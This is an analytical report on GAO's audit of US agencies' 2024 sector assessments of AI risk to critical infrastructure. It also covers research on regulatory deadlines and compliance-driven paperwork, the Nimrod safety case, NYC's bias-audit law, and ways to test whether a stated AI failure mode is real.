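Partial credit covers assessments that varied widely in completeness. GAO says that "most" of the assessments identified threats, vulnerabilities and impact, which are three of the four factors. An assessment that listed only threats would have received the same mark, and the published scores don't show how many did only that.

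The six scores also partly depend on one another. An assessment without likelihoods can't get full credit for identifying risks or any credit for the level of risk. According to GAO, the missing levels of risk also helped prevent agencies from fully mapping their safeguards. That connection is weaker, because an engineer can say that a backup sensor protects against a faulty main sensor without estimating how often the main one fails, and seven assessments included some mapping without any level of risk. But the missing likelihoods alone were enough to keep 16 of the 17 assessments from getting full credit across all six activities, so the activities on which the assessments differ are more informative.

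### Scores for individual sectors

GAO withheld sector names from its specific findings, but it also published a table that lists, by sector name, how many activities each sector's assessment addressed fully, partly or not at all. Readers can work out every score from these counts and the totals above.

The assessment for government services and facilities got full credit for two activities and no credit for the other four. Every assessment got at least partial credit for its method and full credit for uses, so those must be the two. Its four zeros therefore include the only zero for identifying risks and the only zero for identifying mitigation strategies, which means every other assessment got partial credit for risks and full credit for mitigation strategies. Each sector's counts then determine the remaining scores, for method and mapping. Finance, for example, had two full, two partial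 and two zero scores. Its full scores must be for uses and mitigation strategies, so its method and its risks got partial credit and its mapping got none.

| Assessments | Method | Uses | Risks | Level of risk | Mitigation strategies | Mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy; health; communications; elections; emergency services; nuclear | Full | Full | Partial | None | Full | Partial |
| Transport; chemical; commercial facilities; critical manufacturing; dams; defense industrial base; food and agriculture; information technology | Full | Full | Partial | None | Full | None |
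| Finance | Partial | Full | Partial | None | Full | None |
| Water and wastewater | Partial | Full | Partial | None | Full | Partial |
| Government services and facilities | Full | Full | None | None | None | None |

The energy and health assessments received identical scores, although the Department of Energy published a summary and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) apparently did not. The audit therefore doesn't support treating the apparent lack of a published summary from HHS as a sign that its assessment was worse.

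The finance score shows why the Treasury's public report can't stand in for its confidential assessment. The public report explains whom the Treasury interviewed and what it excluded, which the auditors wanted to see under method, but the confidential assessment lacked at least some information of this kind. GAO describes one assessment that gave its purpose, scope and approach but not its sources or constraints. This must be the finance or the water assessment, because no others lost credit for their method.

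The assessment of government services and facilities is by far the weakest. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, shares responsibility for this sector with the Federal Protective Service, a part of DHS. The assessment scored zero for identifying risks, which under the scoring rule means that the auditors found no threats, vulnerabilities, likelihoods or impacts in it. They found no mitigation strategies either. It therefore appears to have failed even the order's low standard, yet the White House counted it as delivered in January 2024. This is the best available evidence that readers can learn little about a document's contents from the fact that it was delivered.

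Readers can't tell which assessment stated likelihood, or which sectors most of GAO's quoted examples came from. The scores don't show that the energy assessment is better than the transport one, except in mapping. Two assessments with the same scores could differ greatly in how well their authors understood the sector.

### Why the same parts were missing

Agencies gave GAO three explanations. They said 90 days was too short to do the work properly. Most also said that AI was changing quickly and that they had little data on how their sectors used it or what had gone wrong. And most had followed DHS's template and guidance, which did not cover everything the auditors later looked for.

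The scores fit the third explanation best. CISA's template had sections for the method, the uses of AI and mitigation strategies, and the 17 assessments earned 48 of a possible 51 full scores for them. The template left out the level of risk and mapping, and the assessments earned none of the 34 possible full scores for those. The template had a place for risks but not for their likelihood, and 16 of the 17 assessments got partial credit for that item.

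A short deadline alone would probably have produced more varied gaps, with some agencies running out of time on their safeguards and others on their methods. A lack of data could explain why almost nobody estimated likelihood, but not why ten assessments failed to link safeguards to risks, because making those links requires no statistics.

The original 90-day deadline does not fully explain CISA's difficulty with likelihood. CISA issued a new version of the template in August 2024, seven months after the deadline, and GAO found that it still did not fully address likelihood. Time may still have mattered, since an agency with six months might have compared the first template with NIST's older guide and noticed what was missing.

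All 17 assessments got full credit for identifying uses of AI, despite the complaint about data. David Hinchman, who led the audit, said in GAO's podcast *Artificial Intelligence Could Improve Critical Infrastructure Services, But It Comes with Risks* (2024) that agencies had struggled to identify a specific instance of an AI technology in a specific system. The assessments still got full credit because the auditors accepted potential uses as well as actual ones and did not require a particular system. One assessment, for example, said that AI helps to ensure the safety of infrastructure, find operational efficiencies and support decisions, which an official could write without knowing of any plant that uses AI in these ways.

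The agencies' statements to the auditors matter more than the perfect scores to anyone looking for failure modes, because identifying a failure mode starts with a specific system. If the agencies had trouble finding specific systems, many of the risks they listed probably describe what AI in general might do to a sector.

#### What the gaps say about effort

An agency that completed CISA's template exactly as written would have received full credit for three activities, partial credit for one and none for two. Eight of the assessments, including the one for transport, received these same scores. Six more, including those for energy and health, differed only because they partly mapped their safeguards.

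Gaps that follow the template so closely are not good evidence that agencies were lazy, but following the template doesn't prove that they worked hard either. CISA provided it for them to consider, and the order did not prohibit them from adding to it.

The agencies' additions to the template are somewhat better evidence. Seven assessments partly mapped safeguards to risks and one stated likelihood, although neither was in the template, so someone in those agencies may have thought about what a reader would need. But CISA was responsible for nine of the 17 documents, and only four of those nine have any mapping. Given that variation within one agency, partial mapping may reflect the habits of whoever wrote a particular assessment, or how much companies in its sector had told them.

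All nine of CISA's documents scored at least as well as expected from the template. The three that scored worse on the method or on mitigation strategies, for finance, water and government facilities, came from other agencies. CISA designed the template, so it was naturally good at filling it in. On mapping, which the template left out, CISA did only slightly better than the other agencies, with four of its nine documents against three of their eight.

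### What a completeness check can miss

A completeness check shows whether a document has the required parts, but not whether those parts are right or even have any substance. The two invented assessments below, of AI in the water sector, are scored by GAO's rule. For simplicity, each covers only one risk.

| Activity | Assessment A | Credit | Assessment B | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A paragraph on purpose, scope, sources, approach and assumptions | Full | Nothing | None |
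| Uses | "Monitoring, optimisation and decision support" | Full | Software that sets the chlorine dose at treatment plants | Full |
| Risks | "Threat: malicious actors. Vulnerability: reliance on AI. Likelihood: medium. Impact: high." | Full | In warm weather, growth on the plant's only chlorine sensor makes it read too low. The software responds by adding too much chlorine, and a town gets unsafe water until staff notice. | Partial |
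| Level of risk | "Medium to high" | Full | Nothing | None |
| Mitigation strategies | "Strong governance and regular testing" | Full | A second sensor of a different type, and a fixed limit on the dose | Full |
| Mapping | "Governance and testing address the risk above" | Full | Both safeguards are for the sensor fault | Full |

Assessment A has a perfect score. Assessment B has three full scores, one partial score and two zeros, the same tally as the real transport assessment. But the manager of a waterworks could check assessment B at the plant by counting the chlorine sensors and finding out whether the software has a limit. Assessment A contains nothing to check and would be just as true if no water company in the country used AI to treat water.

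GAO's auditors might have objected to assessment A, but their published rule sets no minimum level of detail, and some of the material they credited was very general. One assessment's mitigation strategies included "employing risk management models applicable to AI-related risks", which only restates the goal of managing risk. The same assessment made a more useful recommendation to track the sources of the data that go into AI models. Another proposed testing AI systems, installing backups and adding a way to shut off a compromised system. These are GAO's short descriptions, and the full entries may have been more detailed.

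Assessment B also has a weakness. The manager can't tell from it whether the chlorine fault happens every summer or once in fifty years, and so can't decide whether to deal with it before the plant's other problems. Three or four more lines would have fixed this, but fixing assessment A would require redoing the analysis from the beginning.

A low score from GAO is therefore more informative than a high one. If the auditors found no estimate of likelihood, readers can be confident that the assessment lacks one and will be of limited help in setting priorities. A finding that the assessment includes mitigation strategies shows only that it contains something that fits that description.

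### The case for GAO's approach

The missing parts are defects because, as Hinchman explains in the podcast, a measure of risk needs both the size of the harm and its probability. A department that knows only the size will tend to spend its money on the most frightening possibility. Whether anybody could have estimated probability well in January 2024 is a separate question.

An auditor also needs criteria that work the same way for every agency. To judge whether a stated risk was insightful, the auditors would have needed specialists in banking, dams, rail signalling and a dozen other fields. Two specialists in the same field might well have disagreed, and an agency with a poor mark could then have blamed the choice of specialist. An agency would find it much harder to dispute whether a document contains an estimate of likelihood. GAO follows government auditing standards, which require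 enough evidence to support each finding, and it is easy to prove that a required part is missing.

The agencies' responses are only moderate evidence that the scores are accurate, because an agency may prefer not to draw attention to a bad score by contesting it. GAO sent a draft to all nine agencies, and none is on record as saying that the auditors overlooked part of its assessment. DHS and the Department of Defense agreed with the draft, and DHS said it would add scoring for consequences and likelihood to its guidance. HHS, the Department of Agriculture and the Environmental Protection Agency had no comments. The other four, including the General Services Administration, which received four zeros, sent technical comments that GAO did not publish.

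But when auditors have fewer entries to examine, they can check whether the entries are true as well as complete. In February 2024, GAO reported that the inventory of AI systems DHS has to keep listed only two uses for cybersecurity, and that one of them was not AI. GAO recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of what its offices submit, and DHS agreed.

The auditors could have run a similar check on the sector assessments. They could have drawn three risks at random from each document, for a sample of about 50. They were already in contact with the industry councils, which could have nominated engineers to say whether each risk described a system that companies in the sector actually used. This would have taken longer and depended on the goodwill of private firms, some of which might have played down their own weaknesses, but it would still have caught assessment A.

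### What the inspectors general examined

An inspector general has access to one department's staff and internal documents, and could find out how officials prepared an assessment as well as what it contains. The inspectors general at DHS, the Department of Energy and the Treasury have reviewed AI, but their reviews did not cover the risk assessments.

The DHS inspector general's report of early 2025 is the closest in subject, because it covered how DHS governs its own use of AI. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the inspector general credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer and inventorying its AI, but named 20 areas for improvement. DHS had never produced a plan for carrying out its 2020 AI strategy, and it was unclear when AI that might affect people's privacy or rights needed a formal privacy review. DHS agreed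 with all of the findings.

DHS had no formal process for validating the data in its required reports on AI, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. This is consistent with the mistaken inventory entry that GAO found a year earlier. DHS also received all the sector assessments. A department that did not routinely verify information about its own AI is unlikely to have checked other agencies' claims about AI in private companies, which are much harder to verify. This is an inference, because neither review examined how DHS handled the assessments.

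Inspectors general have also examined AI in intelligence work, partly because Congress required it. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (December 2024) reports on an audit under a 2023 intelligence law, which requires intelligence agencies to adopt policies and plans for AI and requires their inspectors general to review them. It came out nine days before GAO's review of the sector assessments, but it covered the department's intelligence activities, not the power grid. The DHS inspector general has also published a report on AI in intelligence collection and analysis, which appears in vLex's *Department of Homeland Security, Office of Inspector General Reports*.

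The Treasury has a separate inspector general for tax administration, who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In September 2026 that office found inconsistencies in how the IRS records its checks on data quality in high-impact AI models, according to *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). The IRS has hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). In this kind of audit, auditors start from particular systems and check whether anyone has examined them. The agencies generally could not do this in the sector assessments because they didn't know which systems companies were running. But these findings are about tax collection and don't show what the Treasury told DHS about banks.

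In the same month the DHS inspector general reported on a cybersecurity directive that CISA had issued in December 2024. It gave federal civilian agencies until June 2025 to adopt secure settings for their cloud software, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all of the mandatory settings. By February 2026, 78 still had not. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the power to make agencies comply.

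That compliance audit did not cover AI, but it is a useful comparison because the directive required agencies to change their systems. Nine agencies delivered 17 risk assessments within 90 days, while 86% of a larger group failed to change all the required settings in about six months. The tasks and the agencies differ too much for an exact comparison, but an agency can submit a weak document on time far more easily than it can fake a change to a setting that an auditor will check.

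No account of these reviews mentions an examination of a sector risk assessment, though other reviews may have examined one. Anyone judging the health or transport assessment should look for a report from that sector's inspector general before relying on GAO's scores alone. Such a report would be particularly valuable because neither sector has a public summary.

Inspectors general may have left the subject alone for practical reasons. GAO began its audit in February 2024, within weeks of the deadline, and a second audit of the same documents could have seemed wasteful. Auditors also need a requirement to audit against. The Interior Department's inspector general noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Development* (2025) that a January 2025 order had rescinded most of the earlier requirements. Interior is not a lead agency for any sector, but inspectors general at lead agencies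 would have had the same difficulty. The Interior report also refers to GAO's 2021 framework, which is organised around governance, data, performance and monitoring. These headings suit an audit of an AI system that a department runs itself, but are less suited to auditing a department's account of what might go wrong at several thousand private companies.

President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025, four days after he revoked the order, including those for health and transport. The DHS inspector general kept his post. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before removing an inspector general. Eight of those dismissed sued in February, and in September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight.

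No inspector general is known to have reviewed a sector assessment during 2024, when the order was in force and the documents were new. The dismissals don't explain that, but they may have made a later review less likely. An inspector general's office keeps its career auditors when its head leaves, so it can still publish. But an acting head who could lose the job at any time has less reason to begin an optional audit of work done under a previous president's cancelled order.

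## What deadlines and mandates do to risk analysis

Agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short to assess their sectors properly. Research on other government work gives this explanation some support, but the measured effects of hurrying are modest or disputed. People also write poor risk analysis when they have years to do it, if they are mainly filling in boxes to satisfy whoever ordered the document. More time will help an agency that was rushed, but one that was filling in boxes will probably produce a longer document with the same gaps.

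### What haste does

The best-known study of official deadlines is *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has worked to target dates. By 2008 it promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Carpenter and his colleaguesDrug compared the problems that emerged once patients were taking drugs approved in the last two months before a target date with those that emerged for drugs approved at other times.

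Approvals bunched in the two months before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious warning label. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the estimates were very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff objected in the same journal that some of the data were wrong and that corrected figures did not support the conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and different colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. The evidence therefore looks stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Difficult drugs might explain some of the effect, since reviewers who are worried about a drug may keep asking questions until the deadline. But drugs that got extra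 time beyond the deadline were presumably difficult too, and they had fewer safety problems after approval.

Officials writing about AI in dams had almost nothing comparable to the trial results that a drug reviewer works from. *Does Haste Make Waste in Regulatory Analysis?* (McLaughlin and Ellig, 2010) covers documents more like the sector assessments, the economic analyses that US agencies have to produce for most major rules they propose. It uses scores for 45 rules from 2008, each marked from zero to five on 12 criteria, such as whether the agency had shown that the problem existed and whether it had considered other solutions. The average was 27 out of 60.

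In May 2008, the White House told agencies to propose by 1 June any rule they wanted to finish before President George W. Bush left office. McLaughlin and Ellig counted a rule as a "midnight" rule, and so probably a rushed one, if it cleared White House review after 1 June. They also looked at rules with deadlines set by Congress and at budget rules, which determine how an agency spends or collects money. The last column of the table gives each difference after adjusting for the other rule types, court deadlines and the length of White House review.

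| Type of rule | Average score | Average of all other rules | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 26.6 | 27.8 | 5 points lower |
| Deadline set by Congress | 22.0 | 29.0 | 1 point higher, easily due to chance |
| Budget | 16.9 | 32.3 | 17 points lower |

Midnight rules, which are issued at the end of an administration, scored almost as well as other rules before adjusting for the type of rule. A smaller share of midnight rules were budget rules, which mostly scored badly. After adjusting for this difference, midnight rules compared less well with the rest.

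The adjustment has the opposite effect for deadlines set by Congress. Nine of the twelve rules with such deadlines were budget rules, so we can learn little about deadlines from the twelve rules' low average. The other three scored 43, 33 and 28, an average of about 35, compared with 32 for all the non-budget rules. The 43, for a fuel economy rule, was the highest score in the study. Three rules are far too few to show that legal deadlines do no harm, but the study does not support the idea that they always do.

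The evidence on haste is also indirect, because nobody measured how long agencies spent writing. In 2008, the White House did not review midnight rules any faster than other rules. In a separate article, *Regulating at Midnight*, Ellig and McLaughlin attributed the weaker analysis to the rush, but acknowledged another possible explanation for part of what they saw. Outgoing officials knew that the next administration would make the final decisions, and may have felt less need to justify the rules. In that case, the analysis was weaker even though officials had as much time as usual.

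A similar explanation might apply to the budget rules. Former White House officials told McLaughlin and Ellig that budget analysts did most of the review of these rules and mainly checked their effect on federal spending. If agencies knew this, they had little reason to work hard on the rest of the analysis. The gap for budget rules is more than three times the gap for midnight rules, so what reviewers look for may matter more than how much time an agency has.

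Losing five points from an average of 27 would make a sector assessment noticeably less thorough, but it would not explain why nearly all the assessments left out likelihood.

Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell's *Deadlines in administrative law* (2008) examined deadlines across the federal government and found that they make agencies act sooner, but only modestly. Deadlines are also associated with interim final rules, which agencies issue without following the usual procedure of inviting public comment first. So agencies can save time by consulting less, which in a risk assessment would mean hearing less from the people who run the equipment. The lead agencies did ask industry councils for input, but a council asked shortly before the New Year may not have much to send back.

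Gersen and O'Connell also point out that a deadline moves staff from work without a due date to work with one. This shift doesn't help much when everything is due at once, as was nearly the case under an order that required more than 100 actions.

### The case for a deadline

Without a deadline, an agency may never write the analysis. Mastrodimos (2023) notes that delay is a chronic problem in federal agencies, which have missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by statute. Agencies that are this late with a legal deadline are unlikely to be prompt without one. Wu (2025) cites a 1980 court ruling that delay can deprive companies and the public of rights and economic opportunities.

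The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, a drop KFF Health News links to the approval schedule. Patients who needed a good new drug got it more than a year earlier. A comparison of safety problems leaves out this benefit.

A deadline is also one of the few things the person giving the order can specify. Congress usually knows less about a subject than the agency does, so it can rarely dictate what a good decision should contain, but it can say when the decision is due. Gersen and O'Connell give this as a reason for using deadlines. It applies equally to a president, since the White House could not have listed the ways AI might fail at a waterworks.

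The history of the sector assessments fits this argument fairly well. The agencies already had a legal duty to assess risks to their sectors, but they assessed AI risks in every sector only after the order required it. DHS paused the work after President Trump revoked the order, although the change of president may have mattered more than the loss of the annual deadline.

Requiring a first draft in ninety days and a revision every year is a reasonable plan. The deadline ensures that a first version gets written, and the revisions let people correct its mistakes. The short deadline is most harmful if the revisions never happen.

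### Writing for whoever gave the order

Several scholars have tried to explain how a document can meet a requirement and still be of little use. They rely mostly on case studies, so their work is more useful for deciding what to look for than for estimating how common the problem is.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage the risk of being blamed as well as the risks they are responsible for. Officials can avoid being proved wrong by calling a failure possible without saying how likely it is. If Power is right, an assessment written to avoid blame will describe its procedures at length, list everyone consulted and qualify most of its statements, but make few predictions that later events could contradict. The missing likelihoods in the sector assessments fit this description, though CISA's template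 explains them just as well.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for events such as huge oil spills and nuclear war. He called many of them "fantasy documents" because the organisations had little relevant experience to plan from, and the plans mainly helped to persuade people that the danger was under control. A sign of the same problem in a risk assessment is a safeguard that sounds complete but depends on people or equipment that nobody has counted. For example, an assessment might include the line "If the AI system fails, operators will return to manual control" when nobody has checked how many people on the night shift have ever run the plant by hand.

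*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, 2012) distinguishes organisations that adopt a rule and then ignore it from those that follow it faithfully without advancing its purpose. An auditor can catch the first kind but will find nothing wrong with the second. A document from the second kind would probably contain plenty of figures on activity, such as meetings held and staff trained, but none on whether the equipment had become safer.

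In a 2017 paper, Drew Rae and Rob Alexander used the term "probative blindness" for safety work that makes people more confident but cannot reveal a problem. A review that would approve a safe system and a dangerous one equally often has a likelihood ratio of 1. To test for this, a reader can ask what result would have changed the conclusion. In a document with this problem, every system passes, and nobody set a pass mark before testing began.

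### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft already had a safety case, a document in which the people responsible for a system argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough to use.

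BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up the safety case with the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, decades after the aircraft was designed, and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of Nimrod XV230, and his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

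The safety case listed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft but did not assess it properly. This hazard, H73, was a fire involving the ducts that carried hot air through the fuselage. According to the review's summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both, so the two groups overlap.

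At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Nimrod Review thought this should have been a "wake up call", but XV230 kept flying for almost two more years.

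BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

The review found that BAE Systems had rushed the work and cut corners, even though the safety case took four years. But haste can't explain why none of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base had taken part, because four years was ample time to ask them. Very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

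Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general had become an exercise in compliance. The people who wrote them followed the same mechanical format each time, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and set out to argue that the equipment was safe when they should have asked why it might not be. Secretaries at consulting firms had prepared some of them. This is close to what Rae and Alexander describe, because someone who starts from the conclusion will rarely find evidence against it.

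The auditors of these documents tended to look at the process rather than the content. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors "tended to chase paper trails". An auditor who checked only whether the Nimrod's safety case mentioned a duct fire would have passed it. An auditor who counted the entries still marked "Open" would have seen, in perhaps an hour, that the work was unfinished.

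One disaster can't show how often a poor safety case leads to an accident. Investigators read these documents closely after a crash, but nobody knows how many equally bad ones cover aircraft that never have an accident. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly and did not want to abolish them. He recommended that the armed forces write shorter ones themselves, give maintenance staff and operators a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that the writers would not begin by assuming the aircraft was safe.

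### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a yearly "bias audit" by an independent auditor if they use certain automated tools to screen job applicants. The city enacted the law in late 2021 and put it into effect in July 2023, after two postponements. Employers had far longer to prepare than the federal agencies did, so weaknesses in these audits are less likely to be the result of haste.

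The auditor has to report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law only requires employers to have the audit done and publish a summary, not to achieve any particular result.

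Few employers appear to have published anything. For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with the notices that the law requires for applicants. The other employers haven't necessarily broken the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The paper calls it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether an employer is exempt or ignoring the law. Employers who expect an embarrassing result also have a reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published audits may be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

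The audits that did appear were often uninformative. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of them from 44 reports. Most reports used data on real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the law allows if there is too little real data. In some of these, the auditor had given imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores should be roughly equal across groups whatever the hiring tool does, so such an audit can't detect bias in the tool.

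Missing data caused a more widespread problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors left these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much difference this could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* got through, and *x* further applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

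s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose that 20 applicants of unknown sex join the 100 men and 100 women in the earlier example, and that all 20 are in fact women. If none of them got through, the rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120 and the impact ratio 0.67. If all of them did, the rate would be 60 ÷ 120 and the ratio 1. The published ratio of 0.8 could therefore reflect a serious disparity or none.

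With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which puts all the unknown applicants into one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Just over half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish results that could cause them trouble. But 86% of the audits omitted the date the employer first used the tool, which the law explicitly requires. The researchers attributed only a small part of what they found to breaches of the law. Auditors had mostly followed the rules and still produced an incomplete picture of bias, which is the situation Bromley and Powell describe.

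The city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential instances in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the comptroller's December 2025 report. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

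The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts bias audits and so may gain from stricter enforcement. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a way of finding violations without them. Its confidence therefore rests partly on a complaints system that would have produced few complaints whether or not violations were widespread.

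An employer that publishes a bad audit result may invite a lawsuit, whereas an agency writing a confidential sector assessment about other people's equipment risks much less. But the comptroller's work shows that the number of faults found can depend heavily on who reads the evidence. Two sets of officials read the same audits, and one found at least 17 times as many possible faults.

The city has also been slow to fix its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the comptroller found the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires another study and published report, this time on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

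### Signs to look for

Some faults in a risk assessment suggest that its authors ran out of time, and others suggest that they were writing to satisfy a requirement. The best evidence comes from a second edition, because it shows what the authors did with more time. A single fault is rarely conclusive, and some faults have innocent causes.

| What a reader can see | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Hazards still marked "open", "unclassified" or "to be confirmed" | Haste, and also box-filling if someone signed the document off as complete |
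| Detailed early sections followed by thin ones, or mistakes that another reading would have caught | Haste |
| A later edition that fills the gaps in the first | Haste |
| A later edition that is longer but has the same gaps | Box-filling |
| An entry under every heading, in words that would suit any other sector | Box-filling |
| Tests or reviews that could not have produced a bad result | Box-filling |
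| Safeguards that depend on staff or equipment nobody has counted | Box-filling |
| No contribution from the people who operate the systems | Haste if the authors had weeks, box-filling if they had years |
| No estimates of likelihood | Neither on its own, since the authors may have lacked data or a place to put them |
| No company names or site locations in the published version | Neither, since there are good security reasons to remove them |
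| Delivery exactly on the due date | Neither |

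## Is each stated risk a real failure mode?

A reader has to check each risk separately to find out whether it is real, because the signs of haste and box-filling apply to the document as a whole. Engineers have two established methods for describing how a system could do harm, and a reader can use either to check a risk that someone else has written. Two quicker tests catch many vague statements without any engineering.

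### The engineers' worksheet

The older method is failure mode and effects analysis. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices still use the method. Engineers list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and record the answers in a worksheet with one row per failure. Worksheets vary between industries, but most have roughly the seven parts below. The example is the demand forecast that goes wrong after households switch to heat pumps.

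| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | What fails? | The model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand |
| Function | What is it for? | Telling the grid operator how many power stations to schedule |
| Way of failing | What does it do wrong? | It forecasts too little demand on very cold mornings |
| Cause | Why? | Households bought heat pumps after the period covered by the training data |
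| Effect | What happens next? | The operator schedules too few power stations and cuts off some customers |
| Means of detection | How would anyone notice? | Staff compare each forecast with actual demand, and see the error grow as the weather gets colder |
| Safeguard | What prevents or limits the harm? | Monthly retraining, and spare capacity on cold days |

The worksheet separates the failure mode from its cause because one failure can have several causes, such as a broken weather station or false meter readings. Each cause gets its own row.

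The harm a failure does can depend on how early someone detects it. This model would start to underestimate demand on ordinary cold mornings, perhaps weeks before the coldest one. An operator who checks the forecasts every day would have time to correct the model.

Nobody can fill in every row for a sector with thousands of companies. A sector risk assessment should at least state which component fails, how it fails, why, and with what effect, because a company that knows these can usually work out the rest for its own equipment.

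### Harm without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis because complex systems can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. The analyst starts from the harm to prevent. The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they give, and what information they get back. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe. Leveson gives four possibilities, shown here for software that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks:

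- **The controller does not give a command that is needed.** The software adds no chlorine to contaminated water.
- **The controller gives a command that causes harm.** It adds more chlorine to water that already has enough.
- **The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** It raises the dose after the contaminated water has left the plant.
- **The command stops too soon or goes on too long.** It keeps the dose high for hours after the contamination has passed.

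For each unsafe command, the analyst looks for information that would have led the controller to give it. For example, the software might add too much chlorine because a sensor reads too low.

This suits AI because a trained model usually fails by giving an answer that is on time and in the right format but wrong for the situation, rather than by breaking down as a pump does. A full analysis takes far more knowledge of the equipment than most officials could gather in 90 days, but anyone can ask the four questions about a risk statement.

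### Two quick tests

The substitution test is to put another sector's name into the sentence and see whether it still reads as true. "Attackers could manipulate AI systems used by water companies" is just as true of banks, so someone could write it without knowing anything about water. The sentence about the chlorine sensor, by contrast, makes no sense for a bank.

A writer can get around this test by adding a few technical nouns. "AI errors could disrupt dam operations, such as the control of spillway gates" seems specific to dams, but it is equally plausible rewritten as "AI errors could disrupt bank operations, such as the processing of payments." It is therefore best to swap the equipment as well as the sector, and to try at least one very different sector.

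The consequence test is to ask what an operator who believed the statement would do differently next week. "Be vigilant" and "follow best practice" are not good answers, since operators should already have been doing both. "Find out whether we have more than one chlorine sensor" is a good answer, even if the plant turns out to have three.

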